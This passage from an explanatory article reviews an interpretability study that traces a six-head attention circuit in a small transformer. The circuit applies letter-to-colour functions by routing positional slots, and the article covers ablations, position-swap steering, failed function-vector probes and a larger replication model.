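3. In the function example, encoder heads 1.0 and 1.2, the two retrieval heads, attend from the first "pink" to D and to S. They copy both positions to "pink". D comes just after S, so it occupies the third slot.
4. Cross head 0.6, the scanner, attends from the start token to the same "pink" and copies the slot information into the answer's stream. This is V-composition with heads 1.0 and 1.2.
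5. Cross head 1.5, the output head, uses "third" in its query, which is Q-composition with the scanner. It matches the "third" in the key of "blue", which is K-composition with head 1.1, and copies blue to the output.

The last two steps repeat for each colour of the answer.

| Colour of the answer | Scanner attends to | Slot in the example | Output head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | pink | third | blue |
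| Second | blue | first | red |
| Third | pink | third | blue |

Where the output head attends depends on a score term in which the query and the key each come from an earlier head's output, as in the last heads of the docstring circuit. The output head copies in the same way as an induction head, but it matches two slots instead of two tokens.

The two sides get their slots differently because the question always comes at the start of the prompt. A and B are at positions 1 and 3, so their positions determine their slots. In the function example, B, S and D are at positions 17, 18 and 19, which change with the length of the prompt. The model therefore needs S as a reference point, with the letter before it in the first slot and the letter after it in the third.

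Tang and colleagues propose that the scanner subtracts the position of S from that of D. Subtraction isn't quite enough, because the difference between two neighbouring position vectors in this encoding also depends on where they are in the prompt, except in the components that change slowly. The MLP after heads 1.0 and 1.2 could make the comparison more reliably, but Tang and colleagues left MLPs out of their analysis because earlier work had found them less relevant to induction.

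### The algorithm in words

The first version of the study also gives the algorithm as pseudocode. In plain words, it tells the model to:

1. Store the question, a table from letters to colours, and a table from colours back to letters.
2. Turn the output colours in the function example into letters, and replace each letter with its slot in the example.
3. For each slot in the resulting list, find the letter in that slot of the question and output its colour.

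In the episode above, the list is third, first, third. As a small shortcut, the trained circuit attaches the question's slots to the colours in advance, so the output head can find the right colour without first looking up a letter.

The traced heads don't account for two steps of this algorithm. Head 1.0 has to find D from "pink", but only the separate assignment "D = pink" connects them. In layer 0, D and "pink" could each attend to their own copy in that assignment and store its position. Head 1.0 could then use Q- and K-composition to match the neighbouring positions, but Tang and colleagues don't trace this part.

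The model also has to choose the right function. In one example, the scanner attends from the start token to the first output colours purple, red and yellow, which apparently belong to three different functions. Averaging the slots from all three would often give the wrong answer. Head 0.5 may help, since it also attends from each S in the examples to the S in the question. Head 1.2 could pass that information to the output colours of S, marking them as relevant. Removing the signal only from the function letters could test this.

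### Isolating the six heads

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Cross head 1.5 contributed most to the logits of the correct colours. In more than 90% of cases for each of the first three answer tokens, it attended most to the colour that came next. Cross heads 1.1 and 1.3 played a similar role and partly compensated for head 1.5 later in the answer.

To find which encoder heads supply the output head's keys, the researchers froze the output head's query and replaced the contributions of all encoder heads except one with their averages. If the output head still attended to the right colour, the remaining encoder head supplied enough information. This test identified encoder head 1.1, and tracing the path one step further back identified head 0.5.

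The same test failed on the query side because neither head 1.0 nor head 1.2 is enough by itself. Each supplies one of the two positions that the model has to compare. Tang and colleagues instead removed one head at a time and found that these two mattered most. Removing single heads can miss redundant ones, so a search that uses only one of the tests could overlook part of a circuit.

The proposed circuit requires the heads to carry information about slots. In a test of this requirement, the relevant activations in the intact model formed separate clusters for the different slots.

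| Intervention | Effect on the slot information |
|---|---|
| Remove encoder heads 0.5 and 0.7 | Clusters disappear from the output of head 1.1 |
| Remove encoder heads 1.1 and 1.0 | Clusters break up in the output head's keys |
| Keep only encoder heads 1.0 and 1.2 | Clusters remain in the scanner's output and the output head's query |
| Remove either encoder head 1.0 or 1.2 | Clusters break up in the scanner's output |
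| Remove cross heads 0.6, 0.0 and 0.3 | Clusters disappear from the output head's query |

This is good evidence for the two routes, but several of the tests remove more than the named head because other heads do similar work. Removing any single head doesn't significantly affect the model's accuracy. Tang and colleagues call the circuit minimal and sufficient, but they don't report how accurate the model is when only these six heads are intact. Such a circuit can be less accurate than the full model, as Heimersheim and Janiak's eight main docstring heads clearly were.

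### Steering the output by swapping positions

If the circuit works as described, swapping the positions of A and B in the question should make the model answer as if the question were B S A, changing its answer from blue red blue to red blue red. Tang and colleagues made this swap only in the values of encoder head 0.5 and froze the query side of the circuit.

The output head's attention moved from the correct colour to the one expected after the swap. Shuffling the position vectors at random didn't have this systematic effect. The first version of the study reported only this change in attention, while the published version also measured the model's answers.

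The answers changed much less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, as the logits of the correct colours fell and those of the swapped colours rose. If the edit had fully controlled the answers, accuracy on two-letter questions would have fallen close to zero, because every colour in the answer should have changed. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the new errors matched the predicted answers.

Tang and colleagues attribute the limited effect to redundant heads, including cross heads 1.1 and 1.3. The swap also left encoder head 0.7 unchanged, which does similar work to head 0.5. Swapping the positions in both heads would show whether head 0.7 kept supplying the original slots to the other output heads.

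### Whether the model represents the function

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a letter's slot separately from its identity, and that it applies functions by routing tokens between slots without encoding what the functions mean. They compare this with classical theories of symbolic thought, in which a role, such as "first argument", is separate from whatever fills it.

The swap supports the claim about separate codes, because it changed only the positions and the output head still attended to one of the two colours in the question. The model's position vectors make this separation easier to learn, because the model only has to keep position and token separable as it moves them.

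Tang and colleagues found evidence that the model doesn't encode the functions' meaning when they searched for function vectors, the single activation vectors that earlier studies found representing whole transformations in language models. They trained linear probes to identify each function from the residual streams and attention outputs at all token positions, but the probes did no better than chance.

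This makes a single, linearly readable function vector unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of the function. In this task, the list "third, first, third" fully defines S, and the circuit represents one entry of that list at each output colour of the example. No single position needs to hold the whole list, so a probe that reads one position at a time could easily miss it.

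The chance result is also somewhat puzzling. A probe that reads "third" at the first output colour could rule out every function that starts with the first slot, which should raise its accuracy a little above chance. If the probes were instead trained to predict the function's letter, they could read it from the embedding of S. Tang and colleagues don't say how they labelled the functions. They may have trained each probe on many positions together, or the improvement over chance may have been too small to notice.

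The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the model stores the function as a series of slots spread over the example and reads one slot for each colour in the answer. The same heads can read any such series, so the model doesn't need a separate circuit for each function.

This method works because every colour in the answer already appears in the prompt. When a model has to calculate something new, it may depend more on its MLPs. *Assign and Add* studied small transformers that add numbers after looking up the values of variables. The same MLP module performed the addition whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables.

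### A second model and the limits of the result

Tang and colleagues traced the circuit in detail in only one model, then looked for it in another with three encoder and three decoder layers and four heads per layer. They also made the task harder, with functions of up to five letters and outputs of up to 16 tokens. The second model reached 96.0% accuracy, and all the important heads in the first model had counterparts in the second. One head in the second model did the work of both encoder heads 1.0 and 1.1 in the first, perhaps because each layer had fewer heads.

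The harder task also provides better evidence that the method is general. There are about 150 billion ways to fill 16 places from five letters, so the model can have seen only a tiny fraction of the longest functions during training. If its accuracy stays high on those functions, it must be able to follow lists of slots it wasn't trained on.

The original model is much less flexible about the form of the question. Moving the function letter from second place to first, as in S A B, reduced its accuracy to chance. The slot mechanism helps explain the failure, because it depends on the function letter being in the middle. But this order never appeared in training, and Lake and Baroni warn that this kind of training doesn't prepare a network for episodes unlike those it was trained on, so a model with a different mechanism might fail too.

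Tang and colleagues say that functions applied to the results of other functions would need a more complex circuit, and that it is unknown whether large language models use a similar one. Most of those models have no separate encoder, but in the example all the circuit's encoder lookups go to earlier tokens, so a causal mask wouldn't block them. A model with a single stack of layers could run the same sequence in four attention layers.

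In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced a related process through three stages (abstraction, induction and retrieval) in three families of language models. Inserting activations from prompts with more examples into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Function vectors also improved accuracy on prompts with no examples. Large models can therefore use a compact representation of a function, whereas Tang and colleagues found no such representation in their small model.
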